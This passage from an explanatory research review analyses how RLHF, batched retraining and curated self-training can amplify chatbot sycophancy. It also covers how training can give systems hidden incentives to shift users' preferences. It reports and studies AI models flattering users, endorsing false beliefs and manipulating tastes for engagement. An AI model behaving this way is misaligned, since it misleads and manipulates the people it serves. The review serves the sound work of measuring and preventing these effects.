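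Human choices don't always fit the Bradley-Terry model, since people may prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The paper contains a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 and the fitted reward still slightly favours correction. A positive $B$ guarantees a positive tilt only if it is large compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average. Then $B$ has to exceed about 0.22 for the guarantee to hold, which is roughly the value that a 55.5% preference for agreement in every pair would produce.

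Because $B$ is defined for each prompt, it can be positive for prompts that take opposite stances on the same issue. For example, raters may prefer the answer that agrees with the user both when the user writes that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs and when the user writes that it doesn't. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward agreement without learning to favor either position on the minimum wage. Balancing the data between the two political camps would not prevent this, because raters favor agreement in both halves of the data.

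Kalimeris's recommender needed a separate vector for each user to serve that user's taste. A chatbot can serve opposite tastes with one set of parameters and one shared reward model, because the prompt often reveals what the user would like to hear. For example, the would-be café owner gives a strong hint by asking for feedback on "my plan."

The theorems treat each prompt separately and allow the reward model to give any score to any answer, so they can't show that agreement learned on questions about wages will carry over to questions about medicine. Experiments have to test how far a reward model generalises in this way.

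### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or more polite, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they might share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, but either reason could explain this.

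If shared mistakes matter much, the tilt should be largest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues call such ratings author-coupled. They conjecture, but did not test, that training on these ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than training on the judgements of independent raters.

A hypothetical example shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If the people who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, the log-odds for agreement are 0.85. If independent raters judge the same answers and only one in five of them holds the misconception, they choose the agreeing answer 46% of the time, and the log-odds become negative, at −0.16, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

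If this is right, thumbs-up clicks and heart reactions are riskier training signals than the rankings of OpenAI's contractors, most of whom were judging answers to other people's prompts. One reason to doubt it is that someone who needs working code or the right dose of a medicine has more to lose than a contractor does from an answer that is pleasant but wrong, and may soon discover the error. Users also differ from contractors in training, effort and mood, so a fair test would have the same people rate answers to their own prompts and to other people's, with the same instructions for both.

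### What the proofs assume

The theorems assume a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum for the chosen optimization pressure. In practice, reward models learn from a limited sample, and training stops short of the optimum. Policies also exploit flaws in the reward model, which could strengthen or outweigh the predicted effect. Some of the results treat every answer as either agreeing or correcting, so they don't cover answers that gently hint at a problem.

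The reward also stays fixed, whereas developers repeat the cycle with fresh feedback. Users' beliefs don't change either, so the mathematics applies to behavioural amplification but not to preference amplification.

### How common the tilt is

To test whether real reward models have a positive tilt, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions from existing benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, adding "but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the answers with public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

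The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model was no better in this respect. Agreeing answers came out ahead slightly more often when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user made a tentative suggestion.

The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. Whether training raises or lowers sycophancy overall depends on how large the tilts are, as well as how many are positive or negative. Suppose the base policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, and the tilt is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest. At pressure 1, average agreement falls to 28%. If the negative tilts are only −0.5, it rises to 32%, even though the share of positive tilts is the same.

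There are two more reasons to treat the 30 to 40% as a rough figure. First, the instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. The researchers note that a reward model might give higher scores to a confident or encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Second, not every prompt contained a mistake. One listed template has the user suggest the correct answer, and one example prompt asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, which can hardly be a mistake.

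The second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on positive-tilt prompts and less often on negative-tilt prompts, as the theory predicts.

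Some match was likely, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the winning answers. It was not guaranteed, though, since the tilts came from answers written by another model that had been instructed to agree or to correct. The test supports the link between reward and behaviour but does not address the link between human raters and reward. The researchers also found more sycophancy in a publicly available version of the Llama model after reinforcement learning than before it. Other studies of training checkpoints have made this comparison in more detail.

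### Reward models that favour correction

Where the tilt is negative, the formula works in reverse. With a tilt of −1 and pressure 1, agreement falls from 30% to 14%.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already found a reward model of this kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked an open chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, to comment on poems that the user claimed to like, claimed to dislike, or gave no opinion on. They measured how often its comments were warmer than those it gave when the user offered no opinion, then subtracted the rate for disliked poems from the rate for liked poems. This difference grew when they used a reward model called UltraRM to select the best of up to 32 comments, and shrank when they used another, Starling-RM.

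Papadatos and Freedman suggest two explanations. Starling-RM learned only from preferences that a language model generated, so it may have escaped the direct influence of human bias. It was also the smaller of the two reward models, and may not have been capable enough to pick up the pattern. They have doubts about the first, because the language model that generated the preferences also had sycophantic tendencies. Shapira and colleagues nonetheless see their analysis as an argument for feedback from explicit rules or other models.

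Starling-LM, a chatbot trained from OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The same reward model seemed to reduce sycophancy when used to select answers but not when used for training. The difference was small and the sample was 100 poems, so it may be noise. The results could also differ because selection picks from answers the policy already gives, while training changes the policy until it gives new ones.

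### When training amplifies the majority

A reward model can also amplify a preference unrelated to the individual user. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a policy that maximises reward without any penalty will always give the majority's answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this loss of minority opinions "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It occurs even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

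The usual penalty for moving away from the base policy reduces amplification but seldom eliminates it. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, and raters prefer the first by 60 to 40. At pressure 1, the trained policy gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. At pressure 5, the odds are $1.5^5$, or 7.6 to 1, so it gives the first answer 88% of the time. Xiao's experiments used pressures of 1, 2 and 10, so 5 is a plausible value.

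If the first answer is brisk and the second is gentle, a user who prefers gentle answers now gets one 12% of the time instead of 50%. Training has moved the chatbot away from what this user likes, which is the opposite of preference amplification. Which effect dominates depends largely on whether the prompt reveals the preference. A user's belief about vaccines usually shows in the question, and a reward model that scores agreement highly will favour answers that match the belief, whatever it is. A preference for gentle answers may not show in the prompt, in which case the user gets whatever most raters liked.

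The base policy also distorts the result. If it gives one answer 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the other, training at pressure 1 raises the share of the majority's preferred answer only from 1% to 1.5%. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two small models and found that the model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer answers are less probable as a whole. When the gap is that large, the raters' preferences have little effect. In the case of sycophancy, the same resistance to change was protective.

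Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, so that the policy's answers match the proportions in the reward model. The unmodified version sometimes produced gibberish, including an answer that kept repeating the word "thank". A modified version, which keeps the usual penalty for improbable text, reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

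This would protect minority preferences but would not counter a preference for agreement. If the only choices are an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeing one, a policy that matches the raters will agree 55% of the time, even if the base policy did so only 30% of the time. From the same base, ordinary training at pressure 1 would raise agreement only to 34%.

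### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the tilt by subtracting a fixed amount, $\lambda$, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They look for the smallest intervention that works. Of all the policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, they want the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that it results from the penalty

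$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with a tilt of 1, the penalty is also 1, and agreement falls from 54% back to 30%. The reward still has its full effect within each group, so training still favours clear corrections over muddled ones. The penalty is zero on prompts where training would have reduced agreement anyway.

The penalty only lowers agreement to the base policy's rate, so a chatbot that was sycophantic before this stage of training stays sycophantic. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation. A developer could use a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, but that limits agreement only on average, and agreement could still rise on some prompts.

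Detection is the harder problem because the developer needs to judge, for millions of answers, whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Without the first judgement, the penalty would also teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. The second judgement is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief by omission, and neutral wording can look much like mild support.

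The effect of small detection errors grows with pressure. If the detector in the same example misses one in five agreeing answers, agreement at pressure 1 ends at 37% rather than 30%. At pressure 5 it ends at 93%, and nearly all of it is in the form the detector misses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which describes rewards that developers can inspect and adjust criterion by criterion, reports the related problem that even a large penalty can favour the more sycophantic of two answers if the grader gives that answer a lower sycophancy score.

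Papadatos and Freedman built such a detector before the theory existed. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, on about 400 labelled examples. Some came from opinion questions, but a probe trained on those alone classified all agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added film reviews whose tone the user had sometimes misjudged, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The final probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

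They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, with a weight that kept the original reward dominant. They tested this using best-of-N selection on 300 poems. With UltraRM, the gap between comments on liked and disliked poems widened as N grew under the original reward but narrowed under the penalized one. Starling-RM's original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

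Selecting from 32 answers is a mild test, however, because reinforcement learning gives a policy far more opportunity to find sycophantic answers that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they did not measure whether the penalty made the comments less useful in other ways. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so its main advantage, that it preserves as much as possible of what ordinary training achieves, has been shown only mathematically.

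## Mathematical models of offline and batched training

The theorems in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cover one round of training against one fixed reward. Companies repeat this training, and by the second round the people giving approval have already used the first version of the model for months. Whether approval then amplifies preferences, as in Kalimeris's recommender, depends on which parts of the process the company renews each round.

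### Two loops, part by part

| | Kalimeris's recommender | Chatbot with batched retraining | Chatbot with offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One vector per user | One policy for everybody | One policy for everybody |
| How often | After each round of recommendations | At each release | Once |
| Whose reactions count | That user's own | Those of many users and paid raters | Those of the people in the stored data |
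| What they reacted to | The latest recommendations | Mostly the latest release | An earlier system |

The biggest difference is that Kalimeris's recommender follows each user separately, whereas a chatbot company pools many people's reactions to train a shared policy, so one person's thumbs-up has almost no effect on the next version. Suppose that over a year, half of the people who discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot become firmer supporters and half become firmer opponents. The two changes roughly cancel in the pooled feedback. But if both groups have also come to enjoy being agreed with, those changes add up. A shared policy can therefore amplify a taste that users have in common much more easily than tastes on which they differ.

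Dean and colleagues distinguish models that give each user an internal state, such as Kalimeris's, from models of the whole population. Most of the mathematics of repeated retraining describes populations, so it can show that approval of flattery has risen, but not whether the same people changed their minds or the people who dislike flattery left.

### What a fixed reward model removes and what it leaves

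Suppose a company trains a reward model in January and uses it all year. By June, the would-be café owner has grown used to praise and would give it a thumbs-up more often. The reward model still scores praise as it did in January, so this change can't make the next version of the chatbot more flattering. The chatbot may still influence the user, but there is no feedback loop.

The January mistakes also remain. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, a policy strongly optimized against it will produce more and more of them, and no new ratings will correct the score. If raters compared the latest answers, they could mark the bad ones down.

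However, fresh ratings can also make matters worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training in which developers keep refitting the reward model to feedback on the policy's own answers. It shows that the policy can learn to produce poor answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and that feedback on those answers then reinforces the reward model's errors. Ordinary training adjusts the policy to the current reward model without accounting for how the new answers will change the next one. The paper adds a term that limits this influence and reports that it prevented the collapse in controlled environments and in a training pipeline for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

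Mistakes that raters share with users are a plausible blind spot of this kind, since another round of ratings will only confirm them.

### Repeating the round

In the earlier example, 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user's false belief, and the reward tilt and the pressure are both 1. One round of training raises agreement to 54%. The result of a second round depends on the reference, the policy from which the penalty measures distance. If the company makes the new model the next reference, each further round multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$ again. If it keeps the original reference and the original reward, the second round solves the same problem as the first, so agreement stays at 54%.

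These figures use invented inputs for illustration. In the last two rows, users also change, so the tilt grows by 0.2 each round.

| What the company does | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original reference and reward | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Makes each new model the next reference | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Keeps the original reference but refits the reward to changing users | 54% | 59% | 63% |
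| Makes each new model the next reference and refits the reward | 54% | 79% | 94% |

Agreement rises to 90% without any change in the users, because training applies the same preference three times. A company that saw agreement climb from release to release might wrongly conclude that its users were growing fonder of flattery. With a fixed reference, any growth after the first round must come from a change in the reward, and so perhaps from a change in the users.

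With a moving reference and a constant tilt, amplification depends on the total pressure, not the number of rounds. Ten rounds at pressure 0.1 multiply the odds by the same factor as one round at pressure 1, so dividing the same training into fewer, larger batches doesn't reduce amplification.

A developer that trains each version from the previous release, and penalises distance from that release, is close to the compounding case. One that returns each time to the same pretrained model and the same example answers is closer to the fixed case. OpenAI describes its GPT-4o updates as starting from a pretrained model, which resembles the fixed case in that respect, although the reward signals can change between releases. If the example answers come from an earlier chatbot, they also carry over some of its agreeableness. Companies seldom publish enough detail to show where they fall between the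 two cases.

### Retraining on the answers that users pick

Compounding can also occur without a reward model. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. Researchers gathered these chosen pictures into JourneyDB, a public dataset that others can use to train new models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study what happens when each model learns only from the outputs that people picked from its predecessor.

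In their model, a person sees $K$ outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next model learns to imitate the picks. As $K$ grows very large, its distribution approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

which is the reweighting formula for one round at pressure 1. After $t$ rounds the total pressure is $t$, the same as ordinary RLHF with a penalty of $1/t$. Nobody calculated a reward or set a penalty, yet agreement in the example again goes from 30% to 54%, 76% and 90%. With only a few options the loop is gentler, since a person can't pick an answer that isn't there. With four options the figures are 46%, 64% and 80%, and with two they are 40%, 51% and 62%.

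Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. The loop therefore stops only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. If the first model gave top-scoring outputs any probability at all, the process ends with just those, in their original proportions.

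A few rounds can therefore mislead developers about where the loop is heading. In the earlier counterexample, where one correction in a hundred outscores every other answer, agreement rises after the first round of picking, then falls to less than 10% over the next two. A developer would conclude from the first round that user choice increases sycophancy, but from the third that it reduces sycophancy.

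The researchers tested the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier instead of people to supply the reward. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The proportions of the ten classes still became more and more unequal, even though the reward did not favour any particular class by design, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

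Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a language model retrained on an unlimited, unfiltered sample of its own text does not change. Real samples are limited, and other researchers have found that this kind of training can degrade a model, but the training has no built-in direction and gets one from people's choices about which text to keep.

Adding other data to each round limits how far the model moves. Suppose the company mixes in reference answers, of which 30% agree with the user, and people choose among very many options with a tilt of 1. If picked answers make up a tenth of the training data, agreement settles at 33%. At half it settles at 53%, and at nine tenths it settles at 89%. Ferbach's team prove a general limit on the movement, but only when the share of picked data is fairly small, which means below a quarter when people choose among four options. The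 source of the reference data also matters, since answers from a sycophantic chatbot would keep the policy close to sycophantic behavior. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when some of the people picking its outputs were trying to mislead it.

Ferbach assumes that users' tastes never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let those tastes drift after each round towards the average of what the new model produces. When the model learns only from picked outputs, the process can settle into many different outcomes. In each, the model produces a single kind of output and people's tastes have come to match it. A kind of output with a large enough initial advantage becomes the only one the model produces.

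In their simulations, when users began by preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began by preferring cats, cats took over instead. Most of the takeover came from selecting and retraining, as it would have with Ferbach's unchanging users. The users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds their starting preference still carried about 82% of the weight.

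When 90% of the training data was a balanced reference set of real pictures, all ten classes stayed near their original shares whatever users initially preferred. Wei and colleagues link this to a theorem that guarantees a single outcome if the share of picked data is small enough. At the sharpness of choice used in the simulation, the theorem applies only if that share is less than one part in ten billion, whereas the simulation used one part in ten. The result suggests that far less reference data than the theorem requires may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't establish this.

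### When repeated retraining settles

A body of research studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the customer becomes more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a company that keeps retraining on the data its last model produced will eventually reach a model that no longer needs to change.

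Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that people generate when the deployed model has parameters $\theta$. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If

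$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. At half the permitted sensitivity, for instance, the distance at least halves every time. Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples people do the opposite of what the model predicts, and the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

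Another of the examples can be restated in terms of approval. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of liking a certain kind of answer before any influence, and each percentage point the system predicts above 50% raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. The system predicts 70%, and the true chance becomes 75%. After retraining, it predicts 75%, and the true chance rises to 76.3%. With further retraining, the two converge at 76.7%. In Kalimeris's model, the prediction never catches up with people's true liking. Whether a feedback loop keeps growing or levels off therefore depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions, which no theorem can determine.

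A stable model is one that retraining does not change, but it may still be a bad one. For example, a chatbot could settle at a very high rate of agreement. The theorem also requires a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which large neural networks do not have. The result is therefore better read as an explanation of what makes a loop settle than as a guarantee that any chatbot will.

Hardt tackles strong feedback, which Perdomo's theorem excludes. He assumes that people's responses contain a stable signal, a part that the model can't influence. Applied to the reward tilt $d$, his formula becomes

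$$d_{t+1} = \frac{s + b\,d_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here $s$ is the tilt people would show without a chatbot's influence, $b$ is the part of the current tilt that reappears in the next round's ratings, and $\delta$ is a penalty on large scores. Hardt derives the rule with this penalty for models trained to minimise squared error. For yes-or-no choices in which the influence acts on the log-odds, as it would in the Bradley-Terry model, he proves the rule only without the penalty ($\delta = 0$).

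With $s = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the tilt rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. If the company always returns to the original reference, agreement rises from 54% to 66%, then 71%, and settles at 76%. With $b = 1.5$ the tilt would grow without limit, but in the squared-error version a penalty of $\delta = 1$ makes it settle at 2.

Hardt concludes optimistically that repeated retraining eventually settles on quality, even if 90% of a click reflects where a platform placed an item and only 10% reflects the item's quality. For sycophancy, this is good news only if the stable signal favours accuracy. If people who had never used a chatbot would slightly prefer correction, with $s$ at −0.2, a company that starts with a sycophantic tilt of 2 sees it fall to 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1, so retraining removes the tilt. But if those same people would slightly prefer agreement, the loop settles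 on agreement and magnifies that preference. Retraining preserves the direction of the stable signal, but the mathematics does not guarantee that this direction favours accuracy.

Updating more often mostly changes how a system reaches the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a system that takes one small training step after each deployment. It reaches the same stable model as full retraining, but requires a stricter limit on sensitivity. Hardt obtains a similar result for updates after every reaction, as long as the steps shrink over time. If they don't, the model keeps fluctuating around the stable one.

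Frequent small updates are less risky than batched retraining when users react against what they get. Suppose $b$ is −1.5 because users quickly tire of flattery. Full retraining overshoots, and the tilt swings from 1 to −0.5, then to 1.75 and −1.6. If each update moves the tilt only a fifth of the way, it settles smoothly at 0.4.

Delay has another effect if people change gradually. Perdomo's model assumes that users respond fully to each version before the company collects its data. Suppose instead that they cover a tenth of the remaining distance to their full response each month. A company that retrains monthly would then pick up 10% of the response to each version, while one that retrains twice a year would pick up 47%. Retraining less often therefore means fewer rounds, with more change in each. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a version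 of the theory with time-dependent responses, where retraining still converges under a more general limit on sensitivity.

### When training rewards influence over users

None of the systems described so far gains anything by changing people, but Perdomo's example shows how one could. If the company chose the prediction with the lowest error after accounting for its own influence, it would predict 90%, which would push the true chance to 80%. The prediction would be ten points off, but the outcome would be more one-sided and so easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not find this solution because it treats the latest data as given, but other training methods can.

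*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as its users' interests. An incentive to cause the shift exists whenever doing so would raise the algorithm's score. The incentive stays hidden as long as the training method gives the algorithm no way to learn from the higher score.

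The number of answers over which training adds up rewards can change which behaviour it favours. Suppose users approve of frank answers 60% of the time. They approve of the first flattering answer only 55% of the time, but it makes them like flattery more, and they approve of later flattering answers 70% of the time. Training that rewards each answer separately favours frankness. Over ten answers, frankness earns 6 approvals on average and flattery earns 6.85, so training on the total favours flattery, even with the same users and ratings.

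Training that rewards single answers can still influence users. If people like flattery from the start, this training will produce it, and their tastes may change as a side effect. But the training gives flattery no extra reward for its later effects.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of reward on simulated users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards the same point. A myopic recommender, which served only current preferences, did this to a lesser degree. The researchers judged these shifts against "natural shifts", the changes that would occur under random recommendations. On their measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse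 than a recommender trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

They also trained a neural network offline, on records of past interactions, to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed. In simulation, it did almost as well as a method that was given the true rules for how preferences change. A company could use such a model to reject a harmful system before release. But if stored records are enough to predict how users will change, a system can also learn from them how to change users. Suppose a company keeps a year of conversations and trains a chatbot offline to maximise each user's approval over the whole year. The stored data would then give the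 chatbot an incentive to influence users, even though no live user takes part in the training.

Selection between systems can restore the incentive even when each system learns only from immediate rewards. Krueger and colleagues show this with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more on the current turn, but cooperating earns a full point more on the next. Cooperation represents investing in changing the environment. A learner trained only on its current reward should defect, and learners trained by the usual gradient methods almost always did.

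The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this loop, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it scores well and the loop copies it. This happened even when the loop selected learners after every turn, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated just before. Another method, Q-learning, produced unwanted cooperation in three of five runs without an outer loop, apparently because of the same correlation.

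In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop selected systems for predictive accuracy. Accuracy improved faster than without the outer loop, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, those selected by the outer loop changed users' interests more than equally accurate systems trained without it. The simulation assumed that reading about a topic always increases interest in it, so only the extra change under selection counts as a finding.

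A company runs an outer loop when it tries several candidate chatbots on its users and releases the one that keeps them coming back. Each candidate may have learned only from ratings of single answers, but the trial measures the effects of many answers on the same person. OpenAI's small pre-release trials, which cover usage patterns among other things, are somewhat similar. Choosing among a few candidates is much weaker selection than hundreds of rounds of copying, and a trial of a few days can't detect a change that takes months, but the choices accumulate over a series of releases.

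Krueger's team tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that each inherits the results of another's actions. In a chatbot trial, this would mean assigning each user to a random candidate for every conversation, which would stop any one candidate from benefiting from the users it had already influenced. Swapping reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the normal level, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

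### When batching slows, stops or hides amplification

Longer intervals between releases slow amplification if each release applies no more training pressure than before. A company that releases half as often but applies twice the pressure each time does not slow it. In Kalimeris's recommender, slower updates also delayed the growth but did not reverse it.

To stop amplification, a company has to keep something fixed from one round to the next. It can return to the same reference each round, or include enough independent answers in every batch. It can also collect ratings from people who have not used the chatbot, because the chatbot can't have shaped their tastes, although they may well already like agreement. Batching makes all this easier because it leaves time between versions to measure agreement and reject a bad candidate. Online training allows these checks too, but the system keeps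 changing while people carry them out.

The same interval can hide the problem if the company compares each version only with the one before it. Suppose it releases a version every month at pressure 0.1, with a tilt of 1, and uses each version as the reference for the next. No release raises agreement by more than 2.5 percentage points, which a small trial could easily miss, but after twelve releases agreement has risen from 30% to 59%.

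A frozen reward model can hide a change in users' preferences. Suppose their taste for agreement grows from a tilt of 1 to a tilt of 2 during a year in which the company keeps its old reward model and original reference. Agreement stays at 54% all year, then rises to 76% in the first release that uses a reward model trained on the new ratings.

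## Measurements of preference data, reward models and training checkpoints

The calculations so far assume a reward tilt and a rate of agreement before training, but researchers can measure both. Stored comparisons show whether people chose the answers that sided with the user. When developers publish their models after each stage of training, outsiders can see when agreement rises.

### What raters' choices favour

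In 2023 Anthropic carried out the first large analysis of this kind on its public dataset HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. The researchers took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then looked for the weights $\alpha_i$ that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

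$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, \phi_i\Big)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have equal amounts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a human-readable reward. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which answer won in every version of the analysis, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matches the user's beliefs wins at most about 56% of the time, other things equal. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, close to the earlier example of a 55-to-45 split, which had a large effect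 only under strong optimisation.

However, the feature counts agreement with true beliefs as well as false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated these two kinds of agreement. The researchers had a language model grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The grader matched experts' verdicts 93% of the time on 99 held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to about 42,000 examples from three datasets. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The table gives some of these margins in percentage points.

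| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

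Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters generally like flattery, because much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate. That is a fair reading of HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but it fits Chatbot Arena badly, because the largest margin in that column is for invalid moral claims, which a good adviser would dispute.

Chatbot Arena is also the dataset in which users of a public website vote on the answers they receive. HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers were asked to choose as if the requests were their own, and Community Alignment's annotators were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. The pattern for invalid moral claims is what we would expect if Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. This support is weak because the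 datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models, and the overall margin is slightly higher in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena.

In Chatbot Arena, the margin grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The Chatbot Arena result gives little support to one reason for doubting Shapira's conjecture, which is that users with a lot at stake should reject answers that are pleasant but wrong. However, the figures for both datasets include valid claims, which people may especially want a chatbot to confirm when the stakes are high.

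Requests for personal advice rarely have a correct answer to check agreement against. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues study social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's desired self-image. They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to avoid recommending a direct course of action.

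The preferences in these datasets therefore favored a gentle tone more than acceptance of a mistaken premise. The warm reply to the would-be café owner would have had an advantage because of its tone, not because it assumed that leaving the job was wise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a later version of the analysis, covering four datasets, in which preferred answers were significantly more sycophantic but the differences were small. By the reweighting formula, though, even a preference for tone alone can also increase agreement.

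### Misconceptions and the Claude 2 reward model

Anthropic's researchers also tested people and a reward model on answers to users who were plainly wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them by Claude 2's ratings of their plausibility. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The persuasive answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was much more polished than typical flattery.

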